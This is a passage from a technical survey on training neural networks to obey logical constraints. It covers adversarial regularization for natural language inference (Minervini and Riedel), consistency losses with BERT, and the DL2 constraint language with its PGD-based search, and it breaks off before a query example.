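In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In 2018 Minervini and Riedel applied adversarial regularization to this task. The rules were as easy to write down as those for knowledge graphs, but searching for violations was harder, because taking a small gradient step from a sentence doesn't produce another sentence.

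Their main dataset was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and were asked to write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The original caption became the premise and each new caption a hypothesis, labelled by which of the three kinds the worker had been asked to write. The corpus has 570,152 such pairs, of which 10,000 form the test set.

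The models output a probability for each of the three labels, and these add up to 1. Minervini and Riedel used three designs. The decomposable attention model (DAM) matches words between the two sentences and compares the matches. The conditional bidirectional LSTM (cBiLSTM) reads both sentences word by word, in both directions, and starts the hypothesis with what it computed from the premise. The enhanced LSTM model (ESIM) combines reading with matching. All three date from 2016 and 2017, and pre-trained language models have long since replaced them, so their scores are only of historical interest.

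### Five rules for three labels

Write ent, con and neu for the three labels, with the premise first. Minervini and Riedel required the following for all sentences:

- A sentence entails itself: $\text{ent}(X_1, X_1)$.
- Contradiction is symmetric: $\text{con}(X_1, X_2) \Rightarrow \text{con}(X_2, X_1)$.
- Entailment in one order excludes contradiction in the other: $\text{ent}(X_1, X_2) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{con}(X_2, X_1)$.
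- Neutrality in one order excludes contradiction in the other: $\text{neu}(X_1, X_2) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{con}(X_2, X_1)$.
- Entailment is transitive: $\text{ent}(X_1, X_2) \wedge \text{ent}(X_2, X_3) \Rightarrow \text{ent}(X_1, X_3)$.

Because every pair gets exactly one label, the two exclusion rules together are the contrapositive of the rule that contradiction is symmetric. They are therefore equivalent to it and don't change which sets of final labels are consistent, but they do add terms to the loss.

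None of the five rules makes entailment one-way. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. But some sentences do entail each other, so a rule that applies to all sentences can't forbid mutual entailment. A model that confused "entails" with "describes much the same thing as" could satisfy all five rules.

The symmetry rule depends on a convention about whether two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they don't. In SNLI both sentences describe one scene, which mostly removes the ambiguity. People do break the rule, by assuming a single event when they judge the sentences in one order but not in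 the other. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) recounts that the annotators of an earlier corpus produced asymmetric contradictions without noticing, and found that later language models still judged 49 of 495 contradictions asymmetrically.

### The loss on one pair

For the symmetry rule, the inconsistency loss is the amount by which the probability of contradiction in one order exceeds that in the other:

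$$\max\big(0,\; p(\text{con} \mid s_1, s_2) - p(\text{con} \mid s_2, s_1)\big)$$

One of the pairs that Minervini and Riedel print consists of "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "a man is pushing something". DAM handles it consistently, with a loss of 0.01. Their search then replaced the second "pushing" with "carrying". With the carrying sentence as the premise, DAM gave contradiction a probability of 0.93. With the bed sentence as the premise, it chose another label with probability 0.72, and the printed loss of 0.92 implies that contradiction got only about 0.01. So

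$$\max(0,\; 0.93 - 0.01) = 0.92$$

Swapping $s_1$ and $s_2$ turns a positive difference negative and makes the loss zero, so a search has to try both assignments.

The predictions for this pair also violate the exclusion rules. If "not" is computed as one minus the probability, as is usual, the violation adds a loss of $0.72 - (1 - 0.93) = 0.65$, whichever label got the 0.72. Training with all the rules therefore counts the same mistake twice.

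Nobody labelled the edited pair, and annotators might well disagree about whether a man who pushes a bed is also "carrying something". The rule only requires the model to give the same answer on contradiction whichever sentence comes first.

### Searching through sentences

In the 2017 work on knowledge graphs, the adversary could move entity vectors freely. The equivalent for text would be to move word vectors, but a gradient step nearly always ends at a point that corresponds to no word. Minervini and Riedel wanted readable sentences, so their search edits the sentences themselves and compares the results.

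There are far too many edits to try them all. SNLI contains 37,026 distinct words, and its premises average about 14 words, so a typical premise has roughly 518,000 variants that differ in one word and about 125 billion that differ in two. The search covers a random sample of them:

1. Draw starting sentences, one for each variable in the rule, from the training set or from a language model (a network that assigns probabilities to text).
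2. Make many altered copies. Each edit changes one word, deletes one subtree of a sentence's parse, or inserts a subtree taken from another sentence in the corpus. A parse is the nested grouping of a sentence's words into phrases, so a subtree is a unit such as "with a red ball".
3. Score the copies with the language model and discard those with high perplexity.
4. Run the NLI model on the copies that remain, compute the inconsistency loss of each, and return the one with the highest loss.

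Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, with an adjustment for length. For a text of $T$ words to which the language model gives probability $p_{\mathcal{L}}$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{T} \log p_{\mathcal{L}}\Big)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the next word was, on average, as hard to predict as a uniform choice among 50 words. Fluent text has low perplexity.

Minervini and Riedel print the condition for this filter as $\log p_{\mathcal{L}}(S) \leq \tau$, where $S$ is the set of sentences and $\tau$ the threshold. Implemented literally, this would keep improbable sentences for training and discard natural ones. Their text describes the opposite, and a comment in their pseudocode excludes candidates with a perplexity above $\tau$. The printed inequality is almost certainly a mistake, and the condition they meant is a cap on perplexity.

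Even the intended filter lets strange sentences through. One printed result replaces "adults" with "dogs" to give "Two dogs walk across a street", which is odd but harmless, since the rules hold for odd sentences too. Another replaces "hungry" with "holding" to give "A person that is holding", which is a fragment, and it isn't clear that a fragment can contradict anything.

The search is also shallow, because it edits the starting sentences and ranks the edited copies only once, whereas projected gradient descent takes many steps. Minervini and Riedel don't report how many copies they ranked or how long the ranking took.

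The search did find violations of transitivity, which involve three sentences. One starts from "A boy is drinking out of a water fountain shaped like a woman" and "A male is getting a drink of water". The search made the third sentence by changing "male" to "man" in the second. DAM labelled the first sentence as entailing the second with probability 0.96, and the second as entailing the third with probability 0.93, but it did not label the first as entailing the third. The edit raised the loss from 0.00 to 0.94.

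The model wrongly judges that "a male" entails "a man", when the male may be a boy. Because "and" is computed as the minimum, the gradient lowers that judgement's score, which is the smaller of the two in the body. But it also raises the score for the boy sentence entailing the man sentence, which was correctly low. In the knowledge-graph setting, labelled facts could counteract this wrong increase. Here the sentences are new, so labelled data can counteract it only indirectly, through similar pairs.

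### The training loop

The objective is again the data loss plus $\lambda$ times the searched penalty. The filter adds the condition $\text{perplexity}(S) \leq \tau$, with the inequality corrected.

Training starts from a model that has already learned the task in the ordinary way, and runs for 10 more passes through the data. For each batch of labelled pairs, the algorithm does the following:

1. Hold the weights fixed and run the search to produce several sets of adversarial sentences.
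2. Hold the sentences fixed and add up the loss on the labelled batch and $\lambda$ times the inconsistency losses on the adversarial sets.
3. Take one gradient step on the weights.

The search uses only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients, so it would also work on a model whose internals are hidden. Without gradients, however, nothing indicates which edit to try next.

### How often the models broke the rules

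Before this training, Minervini and Riedel counted violations on the SNLI training pairs. Each figure in the table is the share of violations among the cases where the model predicted that the rule's body held.

| Rule | DAM | ESIM | cBiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence entails itself | 0.09% | 1.00% | 23.76% |
| Contradiction is symmetric | 16.70% | 9.84% | 46.17% |
| Entailment excludes contradiction in reverse | 5.92% | 3.23% | 12.29% |
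| Neutrality excludes contradiction in reverse | 16.32% | 10.08% | 18.91% |

The cBiLSTM failed to predict that a sentence entails itself almost a quarter of the time. The three rules about contradiction together require a model to predict contradiction for both orders of a sentence pair or for neither, so their violation counts can be added. DAM predicted contradiction in exactly one of the two orders for 12.7% of the training pairs, ESIM for 7.5% and cBiLSTM for 25.2%. Violations this frequent can be found without an adversary, by reversing the training pairs.

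A likely reason is that a reversed pair looks unlike anything in the training data. SNLI premises average 14.1 words and hypotheses 8.3, and Minervini and Riedel noticed that inconsistency was often related to sentence length, as the models tended to predict that a longer sentence entails a shorter one. The workers' wording also gives clues to the label. For example, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that negation is associated with contradiction, and purpose clauses with neutral pairs. A model can detect such cues in the hypothesis alone, but after a swap the hypothesis is an ordinary photo caption, which lacks them.

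Minervini and Riedel, citing *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, say cues like these also explain why the training barely changed ordinary accuracy. The SNLI test set comes from the same workers, so a model can score well on it by exploiting their habits, and logical consistency adds little to its score. On SNLI, DAM went from 86.29% to 86.43% (about 14 more correct pairs in 10,000), ESIM from 87.25% to 87.55% and cBiLSTM from 80.99% to 81.12%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, cBiLSTM gained more, from 63.95% to 66.68%, while DAM and ESIM gained 0.23 and 0.58 points.

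These comparisons are between the model before and after the extra passes, so some of the gain may come from the extra training alone. Minervini and Riedel also plot rule violations on the SNLI test set against the penalty weight $\lambda$ and describe the reduction as drastic.

### The adversarial test sets

The headline result is a relative improvement of up to 79.6% in accuracy on "adversarially-crafted datasets". These datasets are built from unedited sentence pairs in the SNLI test set. For each pair, Minervini and Riedel computed the inconsistency loss of an ordinarily trained model, in both orders, on every rule except transitivity. They kept the 100, 500 or 1,000 pairs with the highest totals, then added the reverse of each pair and labelled it by hand. The original pairs already had labels.

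The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after adversarial regularization, on the sets made from the top 100 pairs.

| Model | DAM's worst pairs | ESIM's worst pairs | cBiLSTM's worst pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 47.40 → 83.33 | 55.73 → 71.35 | 81.50 → 93.00 |
| ESIM | 72.40 → 89.06 | 52.08 → 78.12 | 87.00 → 96.50 |
| cBiLSTM | 56.25 → 85.42 | 47.92 → 73.96 | 51.50 → 92.50 |

The 79.6% is a relative improvement. cBiLSTM's accuracy rose 41 points, from 51.50% to 92.50%, and 41 is 79.6% of 51.50. By the same calculation, DAM's rise from 47.40% to 83.33% is a 75.8% improvement. The sets are also small. DAM's percentages fit a set of 192 pairs, which would mean it went from 91 correct answers to 160.

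The starting scores are low because of how the pairs were selected. If a model finds a contradiction in one order of a pair but not in the other, and the correct labels obey symmetry, one of its two answers must be wrong, so it gets at most half of such a set right. Each model scores close to 50% on its own worst pairs (47.40, 52.08 and 51.50). The sets therefore test the same rules that the penalty enforces, on the pairs where the model trained without the penalty broke them most.

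The rise is still informative, because consistency alone wouldn't produce it. A model that picked one of its two answers at random and used it for both orders would be right on both half the time and wrong on both otherwise, so its accuracy would stay at about 50%. Reaching 83% means training usually resolved the contradiction in favour of the correct answer. However, a general shift towards predicting one label would have the same effect if most of the selected pairs had that label, and Minervini and Riedel don't report the proportions of labels.

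A different model trained without the penalty would be a better baseline than 47.40, because DAM's worst pairs are partly accidents of one training run. Plain ESIM scored 72.40 on them, which makes 83.33 a good result but a less dramatic one. The results on other models' pairs support the method more strongly, because the model being tested wasn't used to select those pairs. Accuracy rose in all six of these cases, by between 9.5 and about 29 points.

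The experiments don't include a run without the search. The algorithm could easily be adapted for one by skipping the ranking and applying the penalty to the starting sentences or to reversed training pairs. The appendix contains more examples, pseudocode, and plots of accuracy and violations against $\lambda$, but no comparison with unsearched pairs. The 2017 knowledge-graph paper also lacked a run without the search.

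### Swapping the sentences

In *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) independently tested the regularized model. They swapped the premise and hypothesis in every test pair and compared accuracy on each label before and after. A model that captures the meaning of the sentences should do about as well as before on contradictions and much worse on pairs labelled as entailment, since the reverse of an entailment is usually not one.

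After the swap, the regularized model's accuracy on contradictions fell from 75.1% to 64.6%. This 10.5-point drop is smaller than ESIM's 16.0 points but larger than the 4.9 points lost by KIM, which uses an external store of word relations such as synonyms and opposites. On entailment, the regularized model's accuracy barely changed, from 85.4% to 86.0%, while every other model's dropped steeply, with ESIM's falling from 88.4% to 32.4%. The regularized model was apparently labeling pairs as entailment in either order, an error that none of the five rules can penalize.

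Wang and colleagues left this result open and recommended further study. It may be weak evidence about the method as published, because they used the default settings in the code repository, which evidently gave a weaker model. That model averaged about 77% over the three labels on unswapped pairs, against about 85% for plain ESIM in the same test. In Minervini and Riedel's own experiments, the regularized ESIM was slightly better than the plain one.

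Wang and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative to a penalty, swapping the two sentences in some contradictory and neutral training pairs while keeping the labels. The effects were mixed. Swapping all of these pairs reduced ESIM's accuracy on a stress test with misleading word overlap from 57.4% to 37.7%. Swapping can also make a neutral label wrong. For example, "I bought books" is neutral towards "I bought 5 books", but the reverse is an entailment.

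### The same rules without a search

A year later, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, penalized violations of nearly the same rules without an adversary. They trained BERT, a network that Google had pre-trained on a large body of text, on SNLI and MultiNLI together.

They computed "A implies B" as $\min(1, b/a)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of the two parts, and took the negative logarithm. For the symmetry of contradiction, in both directions, this gives

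$$\big|\log p(\text{con} \mid s_1, s_2) - \log p(\text{con} \mid s_2, s_1)\big|$$

The same penalty also covers ordinary labelled examples. A label is a rule whose body is always true, and for such a rule the formula reduces to the standard training loss for classifiers.

The logarithmic loss can be large even when the model's labels are consistent. On the medical-bed example it is 4.5, compared with 0.92 for Minervini and Riedel's loss. A pair with contradiction probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 gets a logarithmic loss of 4.6, although the model rejects contradiction in both orders, while Minervini and Riedel's loss is 0.01. Almost any random pair therefore produces a sizeable gradient under the logarithmic loss, and Li and colleagues give this as the reason random sentences turned out to be informative.

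They used more transitivity rules than Minervini and Riedel. Both included the rule that if P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z. They added the rule that if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z, and two rules that restrict how P can relate to Z when P is neutral toward H.

They applied the penalties to three kinds of unlabelled input: the labelled pairs with their sentences swapped, 100,000 pairs of photo captions drawn at random from the same topic, and 100,000 triples of such captions. The table shows violations on a fresh set of 100,000 caption triples and pairs built from them, alongside accuracy on the ordinary test sets, all as percentages.

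| Training | Symmetry broken: all pairs | Symmetry broken: body true | Transitivity broken: all triples | Transitivity broken: body true | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 19.3 | 59.7 | 4.5 | 15.2 | 90.3 | 84.0 |
| Swapped pairs | 6.2 | 28.1 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 90.3 | 84.1 |
| Plus random pairs | 1.4 | 26.8 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 90.5 | 84.3 |
| Plus random triples | 1.1 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 90.2 | 84.2 |

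The baseline had the same second round of training as the others, but without the rules. Minervini and Riedel's accuracy figures lack this control. The extra training alone raised SNLI accuracy from 90.1% to 90.3%, a gain the same size as those in the 2018 paper.

The penalties, rather than additional labels, greatly reduced inconsistency without lowering accuracy. With only 1% of the labelled data, the model trained with all three penalties violated symmetry on 7.8% of pairs, compared with 18.1% for a model trained on all the labelled data without rules.

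The two ways of counting violations give different results, though. A model can lower its violations over all pairs just by making the rules' bodies false, which is known as vacuous satisfaction. Li and colleagues saw this shift in the predictions. In one run, the share of caption pairs labelled neutral in both orders rose from 39% to 73%, while the share labelled contradictory in both orders fell from 10.7% to 4.0%. The model did become more symmetric, however, since violations also fell by more than half among the pairs where it found a contradiction in at least one order.

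For the rule that an entailment followed by a contradiction gives a contradiction, violations over all triples fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, but among the triples where the body held, they fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. These rates imply that the body held in about 3.6% of triples before training and about 0.4% after, so the model had mostly stopped making the judgements that would trigger the rule. The rule that chains two entailments shows the same pattern, with violations among triples where its body held falling only from 16.0% to 15.1%.

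Neutral may well be the right answer for most random captions, as Li and colleagues argue, since two photos on the same topic usually have nothing to do with each other. The test sets can't confirm this because their neutral pairs, about 7,000 in total, are a tiny sample of all unrelated sentences. Li and colleagues also warn that without any labels, the penalties can push every prediction to neutral. A larger penalty weight significantly reduced accuracy on the development data.

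Li and colleagues say their method has an advantage over Minervini and Riedel's because it doesn't use adversarial examples. But they didn't test a penalty on searched-for violations with BERT, so the two papers don't show which approach works better. For symmetry, searching seems to add little, because violations were common to begin with. In the first pass through the data, about 98% of randomly drawn pairs gave a positive loss when swapped.

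Transitivity is the rule most likely to benefit from a search. Only 6.8% of the random triples gave a positive loss in that first pass, because the rule applies only when both conditions in its body hold, and later passes gave fewer still. Minervini and Riedel's search looks for the triples that random drawing misses, those where the model accepts both steps and rejects the conclusion. But their counts of violations and their adversarial test sets leave out transitivity.

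## DL2 in 2019: a language for constraints and the search it drives

Minervini and Riedel's adversaries from 2017 and 2018 each fitted one kind of model, so a rule about, say, an image classifier would have needed a new penalty and a new search. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) replaced this manual design with a small language in which the user writes a constraint as a logical formula about a network's inputs and outputs. The system turns the formula into a loss and a search for inputs that violate it. DL2, short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic, also answers queries about trained networks, such as a request for an image that two classifiers label differently.

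### The language and its translation

DL2 builds constraints from terms. A term can be any numerical expression that is differentiable almost everywhere in the inputs and the weights, such as a constant, a pixel, an output probability or the activation of a neuron inside the network. A comparison between two terms ($=$, $\le$, $\ne$ or $<$) is a constraint, and "and", "or" and "not" combine constraints.

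This freedom in the terms lets DL2 express constraints for tasks other than classification. For example, Fischer and colleagues mention a network that generates images of galaxies, where physics requires the total brightness of the output to equal that of the input. In DL2, this constraint is a single comparison between two sums.

The translation gives every constraint a loss of zero or more:

| Constraint | Loss |
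|---|---|
| $t \le t'$ | $\max(t - t', 0)$ |
| $t \ne t'$ | $\xi$ if the two terms are equal, otherwise 0 |
| $t = t'$ | the loss of "$t \le t'$ and $t' \le t$", which comes to $\lvert t - t' \rvert$ |
| $t < t'$ | the loss of "$t \le t'$ and $t \ne t'$" |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | $L(\varphi) + L(\psi)$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | $L(\varphi) \cdot L(\psi)$ |

Here $\xi$ is a positive constant. Fischer and colleagues set it to 1 and found that its value made little difference.

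The first row generalizes the 2017 inconsistency loss. DL2 allows a minimum as a term, so the rule that "is a" is transitive can be written as a single comparison, $\min(s_{12}, s_{23}) \le s_{13}$, where each $s$ is the model's score for one pair. The loss for the cat example is 0.5, as before.

The translation removes "not" by moving it inwards until it reaches a comparison and then reversing the comparison. "Not ($\varphi$ or $\psi$)" becomes "not $\varphi$ and not $\psi$", "not ($\varphi$ and $\psi$)" becomes "not $\varphi$ or not $\psi$", and "not ($t \le t'$)" becomes $t' < t$. "Not" cannot have its own formula because the loss of a constraint does not determine the loss of its negation. For example, the constraint $p < 0.1$ has a loss of zero at both $p = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$, but its negation, $p \ge 0.1$, has losses of 0.05 and 0.09 at those points. "If $\varphi$ then $\psi$" is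 shorthand for "not $\varphi$, or $\psi$".

These definitions imply that the loss is zero if and only if the constraint holds. The table shows this for the comparisons. "And" becomes a sum of non-negative losses, which is zero only when every term is zero, and "or" becomes a product, which is zero exactly when at least one factor is zero. The rewriting steps preserve the property because they replace a formula with an equivalent one. An optimizer that brings the loss to zero has therefore found values that satisfy the formula exactly.

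The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful gradient when the loss is positive. The loss for $t \ne t'$ jumps between 0 and $\xi$ and is flat everywhere else, so gradient steps can't reduce it. The size of the loss also has no fixed meaning. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, point out that one might want $21 \le 20$ and $21{,}000 \le 20{,}000$ to count as equally violated, but DL2 assigns them losses of 1 and 1,000.

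### Two worked examples

One of the constraints of Fischer and colleagues concerns CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It has no class for people, but it does have baby, boy, girl, man and woman, and the sum of these five probabilities can serve as the probability of people, $p$. The constraint is that $p$ must be either very low or very high, for instance

$$p < 0.1 \;\vee\; p > 0.9$$

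Suppose the network gives $p = 0.4$. The left side misses by $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$ and the right side by $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, so the loss is $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$.

Between the two thresholds the loss is $(p - 0.1)(0.9 - p)$, and its derivative is $1 - 2p$. At 0.4 the derivative is 0.2, so a gradient step lowers $p$ towards the nearer threshold. At 0.6 the derivative is −0.2, so the step raises $p$. At 0.5 the loss peaks at 0.16 and the gradient is zero, but any slight change in $p$ makes the gradient nonzero.

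Because the inequalities are strict, the loss jumps exactly at the thresholds. At $p = 0.1$ the two sides of the first comparison are equal, so that comparison has a loss of $\xi = 1$ and the whole constraint has a loss of 0.8. At $p = 0.1001$ the constraint's loss is only 0.00008. Exact ties are rare in computer arithmetic, so this seldom matters.

The full constraint joins 20 conditions of this kind with "and", one for each group of related classes. If the network assigns probability 0.4 to the people group, 0.6 to another group and 0 to the rest, the loss is $0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30$, and gradient descent lowers the probability of the people group and raises that of the other.

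An "if-then" rule turns into a longer product. Suppose the transitivity rule uses a threshold, so that a score above 0.5 counts as a yes. The rule then reads: $s_{12} \le 0.5$, or $s_{23} \le 0.5$, or $s_{13} > 0.5$. The cat example's scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of

$$0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.024$$

The gradient raises the head's score with strength $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ and lowers the two body scores with strengths 0.06 and 0.08. Unlike under the minimum, all three scores receive a gradient, but the strength of each depends on how far the other two scores are from the threshold.

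### The argument against Probabilistic Soft Logic

Fischer and colleagues defend their translation by comparing it with Probabilistic Soft Logic (PSL), an earlier system that also translates formulas into functions with gradients, over variables between 0 and 1. Their example has two such variables, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the constraint that both equal 1. For PSL they give the loss

$$\max(x_0 + x_1 - 1,\; 0)$$

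At the starting point $(0.2, 0.2)$ the sum inside is −0.6, so the function's gradient is $(0, 0)$. Gradient descent can't move, although the constraint doesn't hold. DL2's loss is $|x_0 - 1| + |x_1 - 1|$, which is 1.6 at the same point and has the gradient $(-1, -1)$, so a descent step raises both variables toward 1.

The printed PSL formula can't be a loss, because it is 0 at the starting point and 1 at the solution. Flinkow and colleagues list the same expression as the "and" of Łukasiewicz logic, where 1 means true. The corresponding loss is one minus that expression. It is also flat at $(0.2, 0.2)$, so the argument still holds. The argument gets stronger with more conditions, because the flat region grows from half of the unit square for two variables to more than 99% of the five-dimensional unit cube for five.

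A user could avoid this objection to the formula for "and" by penalizing the two conditions separately. The sum of the two penalties, $\max(1 - x_0, 0) + \max(1 - x_1, 0)$, equals DL2's loss everywhere in the unit square. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that Bach and colleagues had used penalties of this form in 2017, for conjunctions of linear constraints on variables between 0 and 1. DL2 adds support for "or", "not", non-linear terms and variables that are not limited to that range.

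### From a probability to a game

A constraint in DL2 can contain two kinds of variable. The first, $x$, stands for one or more samples from the data. The second, $z$, stands for inputs over which the constraint says "for all". In a robustness constraint, for example, $x$ is a photograph and $z$ is any slightly altered version of it. Training should find the weights $\theta$ that make the constraint hold for as large a share of the data as possible:

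$$\arg\max_\theta \; \Pr_{x}\big[\forall z \in A:\; \varphi(x, z, \theta)\big]$$

where $A$ is the set of values that $z$ may take. Fischer and colleagues turn this into a game between two players in a few steps.

A constraint fails for a sample as soon as one $z$ breaks it, so maximizing the probability that no $z$ does is the same as minimizing the probability that some $z$ does. The probability of an event is the average of an indicator, a function that is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The indicator of "some $z$ breaks the constraint" is the largest value that the indicator takes over all $z$. The objective is therefore

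$$\arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{z \in A} \big[\neg\varphi(x, z, \theta)\big]\Big]$$

where the inner square brackets stand for the indicator. This has the shape of the objective that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial examples, with an indicator in place of the loss. The adversary looks for a value $z^*$ that breaks the constraint, and the optimizer looks for weights with which the constraint holds there.

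Up to this point the steps are exact, but an indicator has no useful gradient, so both players need a substitute. For the adversary, the theorem supplies one. The negated constraint holds exactly where its own loss is zero, so the adversary can minimize that loss:

$$z^*(x, \theta) = \arg\min_{z \in A} L(\neg\varphi)(x, z, \theta)$$

If a counterexample exists, the minimum is zero and every point that reaches it is a counterexample. If none exists, the minimum is positive and the adversary returns a point where the constraint holds. The optimizer's loss is then zero, so the constraint has no effect on that training step.

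The optimizer minimizes the average of $L(\varphi)(x, z^*, \theta)$ over the training set. This changes the goal, because the probability depends only on how often violations occur, while the loss also depends on their size. A network that violates a constraint by 0.5 on 1% of samples has an average loss of 0.005, while one that violates it by 0.001 on half of the samples has an average loss of 0.0005. Training therefore favors the second network, even though it violates the constraint 50 times as often.

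Some constraints have no $z$, such as the requirement that the network give a photograph labelled "car" a higher score for truck than for dog. Fischer and colleagues call these training set constraints. The adversary has nothing to choose, so the method reduces to an average-case penalty on the training data. In the version they call global, the same requirement covers every valid image near the photograph, so the adversary can search, but only within a small neighbourhood of a training image.

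### Keeping the search inside its region

To show why the adversary's loss can be hard to minimize, Fischer and colleagues use a robustness constraint. If an altered image $z$ differs from the original $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every pixel, the network's score for the correct label $y$ must exceed a threshold $\delta$:

$$\|x - z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{logit}_\theta(z)_y > \delta$$

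A logit is the network's raw score for a label, before the final step that converts scores into probabilities, and $\|x - z\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. The adversary wants the negation, in which $z$ stays close to $x$ and the score is at most $\delta$. Its loss is

$$\max(0,\; \|x - z\|_\infty - \varepsilon) + \max(0,\; \text{logit}_\theta(z)_y - \delta)$$

The two parts are on different scales. If pixels lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the penalty for leaving the region is at most 0.7, while a logit can change by several units. The score therefore dominates the gradient steps, and the distance has little effect. The search may end at an image far from the original, which satisfies the constraint vacuously and so gives the optimizer no training signal.

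Fischer and colleagues solve this by taking the condition on the input out of the loss. DL2 identifies conditions that confine $z$ to a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points, if a fast method exists for moving an outside point to the nearest point of the set. Balls and line segments qualify. For the ball in the example, which is really a box, the method is to cut off each pixel's change at $\varepsilon$. The adversary then minimizes the rest of the negated constraint, $\psi$, inside the set $B$:

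$$z^*(x, \theta) = \arg\min_{z \in B} L(\psi)(x, z, \theta)$$

In the example, only the part about the score remains in the loss. PGD searches for $z$ inside $B$, so the loss no longer involves a trade-off between the distance and the score.

The experiments use a similar constraint, which requires the logarithm of the correct label's probability to exceed $\delta = 0.52$. No network could satisfy this as written, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues (2021), in *Property-driven Training*, interpret the constraint as requiring a probability of at least 0.52, which is surely the intended meaning. They add that any threshold above one half guarantees that the correct label is the network's top choice.

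### The training algorithm

The whole procedure is short:

1. Split the constraint $\varphi$ into the convex set $B$ and the remaining formula $\psi$, which is the negation of $\varphi$ without the conditions that define $B$. This happens once, before training.
2. Repeat the following steps for a fixed number of passes through the data.
3. Draw a small batch of samples $x$ from the training set.
4. Hold the weights fixed. For each $x$, run PGD to find a $z^*$ in $B$ that makes $L(\psi)$ as small as possible.
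5. Hold each $z^*$ fixed and take a gradient step on the weights to reduce $L(\varphi)(x, z^*, \theta)$.

In the experiments, Fischer and colleagues also added the ordinary loss on labelled data. The search in step 4 took 5 to 50 PGD steps, depending on the constraint and dataset.

If step 5 is implemented literally, the penalty depends on how far $z^*$ lies inside the region. The loss of an "if-then" constraint is a product, and the factor for the "if" part measures that distance. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and a $z^*$ at distance 0.25, the factor is 0.05, so the penalty is a twentieth of the shortfall in the score. Points deep inside the region would count for more than points near its edge, for no good reason. Leaving the region out of $\varphi$ fixes this, since $z^*$ lies in $B$ anyway. The robustness constraint in the experiments already has this form, with the region attached to the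 "for all".

### A counterexample or the worst violation

The adversary minimizes the loss of the negated constraint. This loss is zero at any violation, so the search stops at the first one it finds, even if larger violations exist.

A made-up network with a single input $z$ between 0 and 1 shows the effect. Its output is $p = 0.3 + 0.6z$, and the constraint is $p \le 0.5$. The negation is $p > 0.5$, with a loss of $0.5 - p$ when $p$ is below 0.5. If the search starts at $z = 0$ and moves in steps of 0.1, the output goes through 0.36, 0.42 and 0.48 and reaches 0.54 at $z = 0.4$. The loss and its gradient are both zero there, so further steps don't move the point. The constraint is violated by 0.04 at this point, compared with 0.4 at $z = 1$, where the violation is largest.

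Maximizing the constraint's own loss, $\max(p - 0.5, 0)$, has the opposite weakness. The constraint holds at $z = 0$, so the loss is flat there and the search can't start. From any point beyond the threshold, the search would climb all the way to $z = 1$. Running DL2's search first and this one second would move from satisfied points towards violations, and then from small violations to large ones. Ordinary adversarial training avoids this problem because the usual loss for classifiers has a slope on both sides of the decision boundary.

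For the goal Fischer and colleagues start from, any counterexample is as good as the worst one, because the probability depends only on whether a counterexample exists. Which one the search finds does affect the loss that the optimizer reduces. In the example, training could bring $p$ down to 0.5 at $z = 0.4$ by making the line less steep. The output at $z = 1$ would still be 0.8, and later searches would have to find the remaining violations gradually.

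The effect is worse for "if-then" rules whose body depends on the network's outputs. In the transitivity rule with thresholds, a search that stops at the first violation might return scores of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49. The gradient on the head's score is then $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$, which is too small for the network to learn much from the counterexample. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would give a gradient of 0.12.

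In practice, though, a large step can carry the search well past the threshold, so the size of the violation depends partly on the step size. If the starting point already violates the constraint, the search returns it unchanged, which amounts to an average-case penalty when the starting points are random. As written, DL2's penalty therefore lies between the average case and the worst case.

This reading rests on the paper's equations for the adversary and its pseudocode, but later accounts describe the search differently. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan write that DL2 uses PGD to find the worst possible perturbation, and in their own 2024 experiments, which build on those of Fischer and colleagues, the search maximizes the constraint's loss. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, also write the inner step as a maximum.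 The 2024 experiments used between 3 and 70 random restarts per search. Restarts help with DL2's loss because gradient ascent can only begin from a point that already breaks the constraint.

### Querying a trained network

When answering a query, the search can stop at the first solution, because the user wants any input that meets the conditions. In the query, "find" names the variables and their dimensions, and "where" states the constraint. Optionally, "init" gives starting values and "return" specifies what to compute from the solution.

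The following query, adapted from one that Fischer and colleagues print, looks for a photograph that is almost the same as a given picture of a deer but that the network classifies as a truck, which is class 9:

```
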